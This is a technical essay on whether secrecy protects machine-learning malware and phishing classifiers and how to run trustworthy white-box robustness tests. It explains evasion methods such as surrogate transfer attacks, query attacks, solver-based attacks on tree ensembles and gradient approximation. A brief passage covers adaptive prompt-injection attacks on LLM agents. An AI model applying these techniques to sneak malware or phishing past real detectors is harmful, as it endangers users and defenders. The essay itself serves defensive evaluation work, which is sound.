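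One algorithm, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and Midnight Blue found that consumer hardware could try them all in minutes. Crypto Museum cites one of the developers as saying that the reduction was a condition of export approval and was plainly visible in the code.

Nobody can say how many people were already decrypting TEA1 traffic during the 28 years before its details became public, because every manufacturer with access to the code could have seen the weakness, and passive eavesdropping leaves no trace. ETSI, the body responsible for the standard, pointed out that the research had found no weaknesses in two other algorithms, TEA2 and TEA3, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. Exposure did the most harm to TEA1 because its security depended on secrecy. A classifier is closer to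 TEA1 than to the other two, because an attacker who knows everything about it can usually evade it.

In 2025 the same firm published six more flaws. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that one was in an added layer of encryption, which was based on AES-128, a well-regarded public cipher, but reduced the effective key from 128 bits to 56. Schneier (2025) notes in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that the researchers discovered this only after extracting the algorithm from another manufacturer's radio, and that it was unclear whether the people using the encryption knew about the shorter key.

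### Why the cases don't give a leak rate

These cases show how secrets get out but not how often, because nobody has a list of the secret models that never leaked. A filter that has stayed secret on a company's servers for ten years doesn't make the news, and neither does one that criminals copied and never mentioned. Most public cases come from researchers, who choose well-known products and publish when they succeed.

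Park and Park (2026) write in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that they know of no rigorous empirical test of the usual arguments against secrecy. They suggest that realistic data are hard to get, and that even good data wouldn't show what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it.

A single long-lived secret is also weak evidence of how often secrets leak. If a secret has the same chance $h$ of leaking each year, it survives $t$ years with probability $(1-h)^t$. It has a 24% chance of lasting 28 years if $h$ is 5%, and a 75% chance if $h$ is 1%. The TETRA algorithms' 28 years of secrecy are therefore consistent with both rates. The difference matters to a company planning for the next decade, because the chance of a leak within ten years is 40% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

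For a model on customers' machines, the missing rate hardly matters. The debugger that worked on Chrome also works on other programs, and a developer who ships a model should assume that anyone determined enough can get the details. If a model never leaves the server, attackers can probably still build a useful surrogate when its answers are detailed and queries are cheap, but that doesn't mean they will get the weights.

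How long a secret has to last also depends on how soon the company will replace the system it protects. If a company retrains its filter every month, weights stolen last year belong to a model that no longer exists. Apple's reply about NeuralHash relied on this argument, which holds only if the new version differs enough that attacks on the old one fail. Attacks can survive updates, as the 2016 technique did through seven years of changes to Chrome.

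### Attackers improve over a system's life

People who favour worst-case testing argue that a system has to withstand attacks for as long as it is in use, even if a developer finds that no current attacker can reverse-engineer the model. The defender chooses a design and can't easily change it, while attackers can keep trying, and the most skilled can share what they find with the rest.

In the Cylance case, for example, it took skilled analysts to find the game's strings, but CERT warned that an unsophisticated attacker could use them just by appending text to a file. General attack tools are also public. CERT advised developers to test their products with three collections of them, CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which attackers can get just as easily. Faster computers also help attackers. An ordinary computer can now try 4.3 billion keys in minutes, while one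 from 1995 would have taken far longer.

Defenders learn too, and a product that updates automatically can change faster than a radio standard. The argument is strongest for systems that are hard to replace and for weaknesses that remain after the system is replaced.

Pavlovic also objects to cryptographers' assumption that the attacker will find any feasible attack that exists. Shannon's attacker had unlimited computing power. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman replaced him with one who can perform only a feasible amount of computation, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. But the attacker is still, in Pavlovic's words, "an omnipotent programmer". Real attackers have limited ingenuity, and Pavlovic thinks a defender should be able to take advantage of that.

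He proposes to measure how hard an attack is to invent, as opposed to how hard it is to run. Let $S$ be the code of the system and $A$ the code of an attack on it. Let $\mathcal{C}(S,A)$ be the length of the shortest program that turns $S$ into $A$. The logical distance from the system to the attack is then

$$\mathcal{D}(S,A) = \min\{\,T(p,S) \;:\; p(S)=A,\ \ell(p)=\mathcal{C}(S,A)\,\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of a program $p$ and $T(p,S)$ is the number of steps it takes on $S$. In words, it is the time the fastest of those shortest programs needs to derive the attack from the system. A system would be logically secure if this distance were large for every attack on it, even if some of the attacks took no time to run.

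His example is an imaginary cipher that anyone could break easily, but only with a method that would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that was unproven when he wrote. Such a method may well exist, but finding it would be about as hard as proving the conjecture, so the cipher could safely protect a million dollars, the same amount as the prize for the proof.

Pavlovic says that reverse engineering is generally easy and that obscurity sometimes "wears out", and he assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. But he disputes that reading the code is the same as knowing how to break the system. For classifiers the two are unusually close, because projected gradient descent will derive an attack from almost any neural network in the same way. Attackers still need some ingenuity. Miao and colleagues had to rebuild Chrome's model to get gradients, and then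 find a way to turn changes in a 48-by-48-pixel image into changes on a real web page that a victim wouldn't notice.

Another difficulty appears in Pavlovic's own formalism. He remarks that the fastest program for producing an attack is one that already contains the attack and prints it. He excludes such programs because they construct nothing, but attackers have no reason to exclude them. Once one person has constructed an attack and shared it, everyone else can start from the finished attack, and the logical distance no longer protects the system.

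AI tools have probably shortened that period. Park and Park reported in October 2026 that these tools have made the search for software vulnerabilities far more efficient and opened it to many more people. They also reported a growing backlog of known but unpatched flaws, because humans still have to check the findings and release reliable fixes. They were writing about vulnerabilities in general, not classifiers, but the same tools very likely help with reverse engineering a classifier too. Much of the work on Chrome consisted of tracing a program, locating a function and converting a file format. A developer who relies on the tedium of such work should expect less protection from it than in 2016.

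### Who looks for flaws in a closed system

Secrecy also affects who looks for flaws. Park and Park model this as a game in which each player searches for flaws in one system or none. Malicious players exploit what they find, while the others report it so the owner can fix it. Examining a closed system reduces a player's payoff by $k$, but examining an open one doesn't reduce it. If several players pick the same system, one of them finds the flaw first, and more skilled players are more likely to be first.

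The simplest version has two players and two systems that differ only in the cost of examining them. Finding a flaw is worth $V_B$ to a malicious player and a smaller amount, $V_G$, to a well-meaning one, because criminals can earn far more from a flaw than researchers usually get for reporting it. Let $p_C$ and $p_O$ be a player's chances of being first in the closed and the open system. A player with reward $V$ prefers the closed system if

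$$V\,(p_C - p_O) > k.$$

Suppose $V_B = 10$, $V_G = 2$ and $k = 1$, and the closed system is less crowded, so a player's chance of being first is 0.3 higher there. Switching to it is worth 3 to the malicious player, which is more than $k$, so that player switches. It is worth only 0.6 to the well-meaning player, who stays with the open system. Park and Park prove that if $V_B$ is at least $2k$, then in any equilibrium, where no player could do better by choosing differently, whoever breaks the closed system is more likely to be malicious than whoever breaks the open one.

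That result applies only if somebody finds a flaw. A closed system could still be safer overall if so few people examined it that most flaws stayed hidden. Park and Park therefore extend the game to many players and many systems. As the number of players grows, it becomes almost certain that someone will examine each system. If five people on average examine each system, the chance that nobody examines a given one is below 1%. The outcome then depends mainly on who examines it first, and a malicious player is more likely to compromise the closed system than the open one.

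The number of players this takes depends on the assumptions. Their calculations give totals that are sure to be enough when one player in five is malicious, and these range from 6 to 4,303. The low figure applies when malicious players value a flaw twice as highly on average as the others do. The high figure applies when they value it only about 5% more, the closed system is expensive to examine, and skill makes a large difference. Thousands of people may well look for flaws in Chrome, but fewer than six may look for them in a regional bank's fraud filter.

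The conclusion also depends on the cost of searching. If $k$ is more than half of $V_B$ in the two-player game, searching the closed system may not be worthwhile for anyone, in which case secrecy protects it. The versions with more players require that at least some well-meaning players can examine open systems at no cost. If examining them has even a small cost for everyone, the proof for very large numbers of players may fail, though Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers.

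The model fits classifiers imperfectly. It counts a win for a well-meaning player as good for security because it assumes the owner then fixes the flaw, which doesn't always happen with classifiers. Cylance could remove the features that were easiest to manipulate, but CERT expected no easy cure for the underlying weakness. Google's older phishing filter remained vulnerable to a published attack for years. If owners can't fix what researchers report, opening the system loses much of its advantage.

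The model also leaves out the case of a company that keeps its classifier closed to the public but opens it to its own testers. These testers are well-meaning searchers who can examine the classifier with almost no effort, while criminals still face $k$. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a design may make a system harder to attack if its builders have already put in the best protection they know. An internal white-box test is one way to check whether they have done so.

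## Measuring what an attacker can do without the details

A developer who knows how long a classifier's details will stay secret still has to find out how much protection that secrecy gives. If attackers without the details succeed almost as often as attackers with them, a white-box evaluation overstates the danger only slightly. If they succeed much less often, secrecy gives real protection while it lasts.

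### Attacking the same files with different knowledge

A tester can measure how much the details help an attacker by attacking the same malicious files several times and changing only what the attacker knows. One simulated attacker has full knowledge. Another develops a transfer attack on a surrogate model and gets one try at the real classifier. A third can send the classifier a fixed number of queries. All three are allowed the same changes to the files.

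Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious files before anyone alters them. An attacker with full knowledge then gets 900 of them through, one with a surrogate model gets 350 through, and one with 200 queries gets 700 through. Not knowing the details lowers an attacker's success rate by 55 percentage points if he can't query the detector and by 20 if he can. The tester should leave out files that the detector misses from the start, because they would count as successes for every attacker.

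The attacks being compared must be allowed the same changes, or the gap between their results means little. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) complain in *REPLICANT* that research on Android malware often gets this wrong. A new attack may introduce both new modifications and a new way of choosing among them, so nobody can tell which one improved it. They gave every attack in their comparison the same modifications and the same access to the target.

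The tester also has to specify what the limited-knowledge attacker has. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such attacks, sorts them by whether the attacker can query the target, what the answers contain, and the quality and quantity of his own data. The number of queries should be based on the real product. If a service blocks an account after 15 suspicious files and an attacker could plausibly get 20 accounts, he has about 300 queries. The number of accounts is a guess, so it makes sense to report the success rate at 100 and 1,000 queries too.

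A weak surrogate attack can make secrecy look more valuable than it is, and a weak full-knowledge attack can make it look worthless. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found that some attacks did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the target itself. These were attacks on training data, but the paper cites a similar effect in evasion. A smoother surrogate can help the search avoid places where it would otherwise get stuck. An attacker with full knowledge could build that surrogate too, so a tester who sees this effect should include the surrogate's successes in the full-knowledge total.

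### Why attacks carry over

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) showed that an attacker could fool a commercial service's classifier while seeing only the labels it assigned. The researchers had MetaMind, an online service, train a network on 50,000 handwritten digits, but they could not see the network's internals. They then wrote 100 digits of their own on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind to label them, and trained a surrogate model on the answers. Next, they added a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, asked MetaMind to label the copies, and retrained the surrogate. They repeated this process, doubling the collection each round, until it reached 6,400 images.

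The surrogate labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind misread 79% of the images the researchers altered to fool it. That figure rose to 84% when they started from 150 standard test digits instead of their own. The same method fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. The changes were fairly large, though, since each pixel could move by up to 30% of the range from black to white in the MetaMind test.

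Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by doubling the set of images for only a few rounds, then adding a fixed number in each later round. Doubling 100 images three times and then adding 400 in each of three more rounds takes 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 for doubling in all six rounds.

Demontis and colleagues used the gradient to explain why this works. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at some input and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker with full knowledge moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $g$, which raises the target's loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$. An attacker with only the surrogate moves it the same distance along $\hat g$ and raises the target's loss by about

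$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The surrogate attack therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of what full knowledge would.

For example, take a target with two features, a gradient of $(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. An attacker with full knowledge raises the loss by 0.5. An attacker using a surrogate with gradient $(4,3)$, which points in nearly the same direction, raises it by 0.48, while one using a surrogate with gradient $(4,-3)$ doesn't raise it at all. The approximation holds for small changes, or for larger ones if the loss doesn't curve much.

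The size of $g$ also matters, because a target whose output changes sharply is easier for both attackers. The surrogate's stability matters as well. If retraining it on a slightly different sample would move its weak spots, an attack on those spots is less likely to work on another model. Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates usually gave better evasion attacks than complex ones, because simple surrogates are more stable and their gradients line up better with the target's on average.

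An attacker improves his chances by training the surrogate on data like the target's, though he may not need much. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, surrogates trained on a fifth of the available data did about as well as those trained on all of it, without querying the target. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates also helps, because a direction that causes errors in all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

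### What each kind of knowledge is worth

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a separate survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", ranks attackers by what they know. It divides knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. Within each category, one attacker ranks above another if the first could work out everything the second knows. Someone with the parameters can compute any score, and someone with the scores can read off the label, so parameters rank above scores and scores above labels. Some attackers can't be ranked against each other, such as one who has the training data but no access to the model and one who has access but no data.

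They then compared published results for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attackers who saw only labels or scores made undefended models mislabel 98% to 99% of images, about as many as attackers who had the parameters. Three transfer attacks, which used the training data and procedure, caused models to mislabel 72% to 93% of images, and a fourth reached 19% on the one model with results. The models mislabel about a quarter of the images even without an attack. The results also come from different papers with different limits on how much the images could be changed, so the comparison is only rough.

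On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best transfer attack reached 93%, about seven points below the best attack with full knowledge. A transfer attack built on unrelated data reached only 47%, although it was tested on only one target, a custom model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data are critical to transfer attacks, and that such attacks may be easier than people thought. They had little evidence on defended models, because only one of the transfer attacks they compared had been tested on any. In those tests, the error rate ranged from 22% to 52% depending on the defence.

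### When the surrogate has a defence too

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) filled much of that gap in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 image models, 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from a public collection of models hardened in various ways.

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets mislabelled 77% of images on average when the surrogate was also undefended, but no more than 28% when it was defended. Defended targets mislabelled 15% with an undefended surrogate and 19% to 21% with a defended one. The ImageNet averages followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. The strength of the surrogate's defence didn't seem to matter much.

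Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate of defended targets, while the best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as many. On ImageNet the corresponding factor was 2.15. Even under the stronger attack, the CIFAR-10 targets labelled most images correctly, with their error rate rising from 12% to 29%. Still, a tester who measures the gap for a defended classifier should give the attacker defended surrogates.

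Since matching helps, a defender might gain by hiding whether the model has a defence at all. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which each side chooses a defended or an undefended model. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

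A defender who has to announce the choice should choose the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. If the defender can keep the choice secret, it does slightly better by picking at random. Let $q$ be the probability that it uses the undefended model. The best $q$ leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from either surrogate:

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q).$$

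This gives $q\approx0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy has saved the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Knowing whether the target was defended helped the attacker by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, this knowledge helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

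They conclude that openness about defences can harm security. The effect is real but tiny, and to benefit from secrecy in the example above, a company would have to run an undefended model about a fifth of the time. A company that always runs its defended model gains nothing from secrecy if the attacker expects a defence. It gains more if he wrongly assumes there isn't one, since he then gets 30.01% instead of 36.41%, but only for as long as he keeps making that mistake.

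### Why malware may be different

Fenaux and colleagues studied only images, and several things that help image attacks transfer are harder to get with malware. They regard image training data as typically public, whereas a security company's malware collection usually isn't. Image models also all start from pixels, while two malware detectors may measure quite different features of a file, so a surrogate's gradient may point towards features that the target ignores. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that researchers usually give the surrogate the same features as the target, and cites evidence that knowing those features matters to success. Transfer rates from such experiments may therefore overstate how often an attacker who has to guess the features would succeed.

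The attacker also has to turn the change into a working program. McFadden and colleagues explain that he can add a feature to an Android app by adding code, but removing a feature may break the malware. Even if the gradients line up well, he may not be able to move in the direction they share.

Many detectors also use decision trees, which have no useful gradient. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of model studied except decision trees. Demontis and colleagues found random forests much more robust when detecting Android malware than when classifying handwritten digits. In the digit task, one tree chose between an 8 and a 9 by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel to 0.028 changed the answer. An attack that slightly altered nearly every pixel could change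 the answers of many such trees at once. In the malware task, the attacker could only add features, at most 30 out of 5,000, and was unlikely to affect enough trees to change the forest's decision.

However, random forests aren't generally safe from transfer attacks. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate a forest that detected Windows malware, then attacked the network. A one-step gradient attack made the forest mislabel up to 53% of files, compared with 45% for PGD, which is usually stronger when the attacker has full knowledge. They attribute this to PGD fitting its changes too closely to the surrogate, but PGD's changes were also about 21% smaller on average, which could account for some of the difference. They changed feature values without building programs to match, and the forest already mislabelled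 12% of files before the attack. Still, the results suggest it is worth trying simple attacks on the surrogate as well as elaborate ones.

The strongest evidence on malware comes from McFadden and colleagues, who respected the limits on real programs. Their attack, REPLICANT, adds pieces of code taken from harmless Android apps. At each step, a learned policy uses the file's current features to choose whether to add another piece or submit the file to the detector, which returns only a label. The attacker trains this policy on a surrogate built from different data. Across seven detectors and three sets of features, REPLICANT succeeded 79% of the time on average.

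They also tested whether an attacker does better to reuse the policy from the surrogate or files that had already fooled it. Over 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, reusing the policy gave a success rate 82% higher in relative terms. An experiment that transfers only finished files can therefore make secrecy look much more protective than it is. The gap between attackers with and without the details can also shrink after a test as attacks improve. REPLICANT's success rate was 21% to 39% higher, in relative terms, than those of the earlier attacks in the comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* compares attackers with and without the parameters of Google's Magika, a deployed classifier.

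### Two evasion contests

People can look for tricks that whoever scripted a laboratory attack didn't think of. Apruzzese and colleagues describe two contests, organised by security practitioners, in which entrants had to beat detectors they couldn't inspect.

In 2020 the contest began with a round for defenders, whose malware detectors had to catch at least 90% of malware with no more than 1% false alarms. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs to disguise, and could see the score each detector gave their versions. The winning defence combined known malware signatures with machine learning and a layer designed to anticipate attackers who probed it. It stopped 77% of the malware entrants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector. They mainly embedded the malware inside another program, and described their techniques as simple and already known.

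The 2021 contest gave entrants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. They had to change each page's code without changing how it looked, until every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams managed this for all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The best entrants earned perfect scores, so full knowledge of the detectors could not have improved their results. Conditions favoured them, though, because the detectors returned exact scores and nobody blocked an account for probing. The entrants also included professional security researchers. Keeping the detectors' details secret didn't protect them from skilled people with good feedback, but a less skilled attacker who sees only verdicts might do much worse.

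### Why query counts misstate effort

Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes. By that measure, the team that came first in 2021 was the most efficient. Testing ten finished pages once on each of seven detectors takes 70 queries. The team made 320, fewer than five for each pair of page and detector.

The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. Third place went to one person who finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated the work, so it may have taken little human effort. Counting hours instead of queries could easily reverse the ranking.

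The rules also affected how many queries entrants used. Once the score of 608 appeared on the public leaderboard, entrants knew they had to use fewer queries to win. The Kaspersky team wrote that it had first considered copying the models, which takes many queries, but changed its mind when it saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the team had already submitted an entry ten days before that score appeared. They still think the leaderboard pushed entrants towards careful manual work.

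A query count also leaves out any work an attacker does offline. The winners relied on expert knowledge of web pages, and nobody recorded how long they studied pages before submitting one. A tester should therefore report the hours and skills an attack took, and how much of it ran automatically, alongside the number of queries. Otherwise, a company whose test attack took 320 queries may feel safe setting a limit of 300, although an attacker who prepared longer offline might need fewer.

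### When querying stops working

How easily an attacker can query a classifier depends on the defenses around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detects spam with four layers of checks. The system looks for automated traffic, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity patterns, and only then examines the content. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts in a short time is likely to fail the automation check without learning anything about the content classifier.

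Even a patient attacker gets poor feedback from such a system. He usually can't tell which layer blocked him, so he doesn't know what to change. The same post may lead to a ban, a request to prove he is human, or no visible response, depending partly on factors he can't control. A query attack compares the system's responses to slightly different inputs, but those responses may differ for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

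Delay is another obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial phishing detector whose verdicts an attacker could see only by subscribing to the product, fetching his own page through it, and waiting for it to appear on a blocklist. If each answer takes a day and each query depends on the last answer, 320 queries take most of a year. Opening more accounts doesn't shorten that wait, though it would for someone copying a model with queries chosen in advance. The attacker can test several variants at once, but he still has to wait between rounds.

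Rate limits are less useful when the attacker needs few queries or can make them look normal. The winners' 320 queries would have come to fewer than eight a day if spread evenly over the 42 days of the contest. A limit designed to catch automated traffic probably wouldn't stop that. Fenaux and colleagues say that proper rate limits can largely counter query attacks, but they didn't test this. Apruzzese and colleagues explain how Facebook's layers work but give no figures for how many attackers those layers stop. A company that relies on rate limits should include them in its test and let the simulated attacker try to get round them.

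Rate limits and delayed answers do little against a transfer attack, because it needs no feedback from the target. Its success rate may be low, but a phisher who sends 200 different pages, each with a 2% chance of getting through, will get four through on average.

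## Running the white-box test so that its result can be trusted

Comparing attackers with and without a classifier's details only works if the fully informed attack is strong. A weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and researchers have overestimated dozens of published defences this way. Much of the work in a white-box evaluation therefore goes into checking that an attack failed because the classifier is robust and not because the tester made a mistake.

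### Stating a claim that a test can refute

The developer first writes down what the detector is claimed to withstand. "Our detector is robust" is too vague to refute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask for a claim that states the accuracy, the allowed changes and the attacker's knowledge. For example, a developer might claim that a detector set to block no more than 1% of harmless files still catches 80% of malware when the attacker knows everything about it and can add up to 5% to a file's size. A tester refutes this claim by getting detection below 80% within those limits. An attack that doubles the file's size may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

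The claim has to include the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector blocks, because lowering a detector's threshold makes it harder to evade but also makes it block more harmless files. Li and colleagues set each model's threshold using harmless files, then reported results at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. At 1%, a company that scans 100,000 harmless files a day would block 1,000 of them.

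Two models with the same false-positive rate can still catch different malware, so their evasion rates may describe different sets of files. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malware that all nine of their models detected. This makes the comparison fair but leaves only the malware that is easiest to detect. In one month's test, 317 files qualified at a 2% false-positive rate and only 54 at 0.5%. A tester should also report how much malware the model detects before the attack, because hardening can reduce it. The hardened version that best resisted MalGuise, which patches Windows programs, caught 32% to 44% less unaltered malware than the original model.

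### Checking that the altered malware still works

The changes a test allows should match what attackers can do, and several limits on their size are worth testing. Li and colleagues hardened one model against changes to its feature values within a small limit. PGD beat it only 2% to 5% of the time within that limit, but about 70% of the time when they made the limit four times larger.

The tester also has to check that each file that evades the classifier can still do its damage. Scano, Soi and colleagues did this in *DroidBreaker* (2026) for several attacks on Android malware detectors. They installed the original and altered apps on a real phone, had a program explore both in the same way for four minutes, and recorded crashes and each app's calls to security-related parts of Android. An altered app passed if it ran without fatal errors, made every recorded call that the original made,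 and ran none of the decoy code the attack had added.

Many researchers had checked only that their altered apps would install and start. All 100 apps from an earlier attack, ADE, installed, but when Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them, 30 crashed and only 8 behaved like the originals. Another attack, AdvDroidZero, had appeared to beat one detector 84% of the time. Only 28 of the 50 apps the team ran behaved like the originals, so the team put the attack's real success rate at about 48%.

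This kind of check can also fail apps that work. Scano and colleagues found that two of the apps that failed after their own attack also broke when taken apart and rebuilt without any changes. *Tarallo* (2025) describes running original and altered Windows malware five times each, because a program may behave differently from one run to the next. The altered malware kept its behaviour in 89% of cases, and some of the remaining differences may have been due to chance. For a phishing page, the equivalent check is to open both versions in a browser, compare what a victim would see, and test whether the form still sends the password.

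Testers often attack the feature values directly because that is easier than altering real files. Scano and colleagues connect the two with a matrix $E$ that records how each available change to an app affects each feature. If $t$ lists the changes the attacker makes, with 1 for "made" and 0 for "not made", the new features are

$$x' = x + Et,$$

cut back to valid values where necessary. For a detector that adds up weighted features, the effect of each change on the score is the matching entry of $w^{\top}E$, where $w$ contains the weights.

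Suppose three features have weights of −0.5, 1 and 1, and the app has only the second. Hiding that feature would by itself lower the score by 1, but if the code that hides it adds the third feature, the score doesn't change. Adding the first feature is the better choice because it lowers the score by 0.5. By accounting for such side effects, the attack evaded both detectors in the white-box test every time. It altered no more features on average than an attack that edited the feature values directly, so having to produce real apps gave those two detectors no extra protection.

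### Attacking the whole decision

The tester should get everything that the developer hasn't justified keeping secret as a key, including the parameters, training data, thresholds and code. Carlini and colleagues recommend including a short script that runs the complete defence on one input. They report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

The computing time an attack needs shouldn't count as a protection either. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a classifier that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

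The attack then has to target the whole system, including any step that processes the input before it reaches the model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. The defence's designers had computed their attack on the model without compression, then tried the resulting images on the full system. In the re-test, three attacks of this kind left the system between 51% and 74% accurate. An attack that accounted for the compression reduced its accuracy to about 1%.

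Compression has no useful gradient, but Athalye and colleagues found a way round that. Let $g$ be the compression step and $f$ the model, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. Since $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, the tester runs the compression normally to get the score but treats it as changing nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them, but it usually still finds an evasive input.

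Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that white-box tests isolate the model from the system around it. They found that all 31 evasion defences in one popular toolkit either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself, and they blame this narrow focus partly on how researchers judge defences. A tester can partly answer the objection by attacking the product as customers run it, with its signature checks and whitelists switched on, and reporting the model's own result separately. It is harder to count query monitoring as a defence in such a test, because an attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need to send the product any queries.

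### Designing an attack for the particular defence

An adaptive attack starts from the reason the defence is supposed to work. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed where it might fail, tried the simplest attack that could exploit that weakness, and revised the attack when it didn't work. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough.

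The hardest part is often choosing the quantity for the attack to minimise. Suppose a product blocks a file if either its malware score or a separate anomaly score is above zero. Minimising the sum of the two scores would favour a file with scores of −5 and 1 (total −4) over one with scores of −0.1 and −0.1 (total −0.2), even though the product blocks the first file and allows the second. Minimising the larger of the two scores avoids this mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure like the sum inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its lowest value may not produce a successful attack.

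*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) concluded that attacks adapted to each defence cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all the defences it studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests that conclusion by measuring whether language models can break published defences on their own.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a standard one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, but the adaptive one succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. A tester who gets such a result should keep working on the attack.

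### Testing decision trees and other models without gradients

Decision trees lack a useful gradient because they test conditions such as whether a file has more than five sections. A tiny change to a feature usually doesn't change the result of any test, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

Suppose a detector has three trees that vote "malicious" if $a>5$, $b>3$ and $c>8$ respectively, and it blocks any file with at least two votes. A file with $a=6$, $b=9$ and $c=9$ gets all three, so the attacker has to remove two of those votes. Lowering $a$ and $c$ by 1 each is enough, for a total change of 2. Removing the vote based on $b$ and either of the others would require a total change of 7.

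Hundreds of larger trees have far too many combinations to check by hand, but someone who has the trees can use a solver. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) sets the problem up as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. These unknowns represent the branches a file takes through the trees. The constraints keep the branches consistent with each other and require the detector to get the file wrong, and the solver looks for the smallest change to the file that satisfies them. In a test on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade, even though they have no gradient and their ordinary accuracy was competitive.

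*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats the solver as the strongest white-box attack on trees and notes that it can minimise any linear cost function. A tester can therefore give more weight to changes in features that attackers can't easily alter. The solver returns only feature values, so someone still has to build a working file that has them.

Exact solutions can take too long to compute for large ensembles. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that an approximate answer is often sufficient. A modified file that gets past the classifier and stays within the limits counts as a successful evasion, even if a smaller change would also have worked.

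For other models without gradients, the tester can use query attacks. These may need more than 100,000 queries for one input, according to Carlini and colleagues, but a tester with a copy of the model can make that many without being blocked.

### Recognising hidden gradients

A defence can also stop gradient attacks, sometimes by accident, by making the gradient useless even though inputs that evade the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients". They trace it to operations with no usable gradient, to randomness, and to very long computations in which the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

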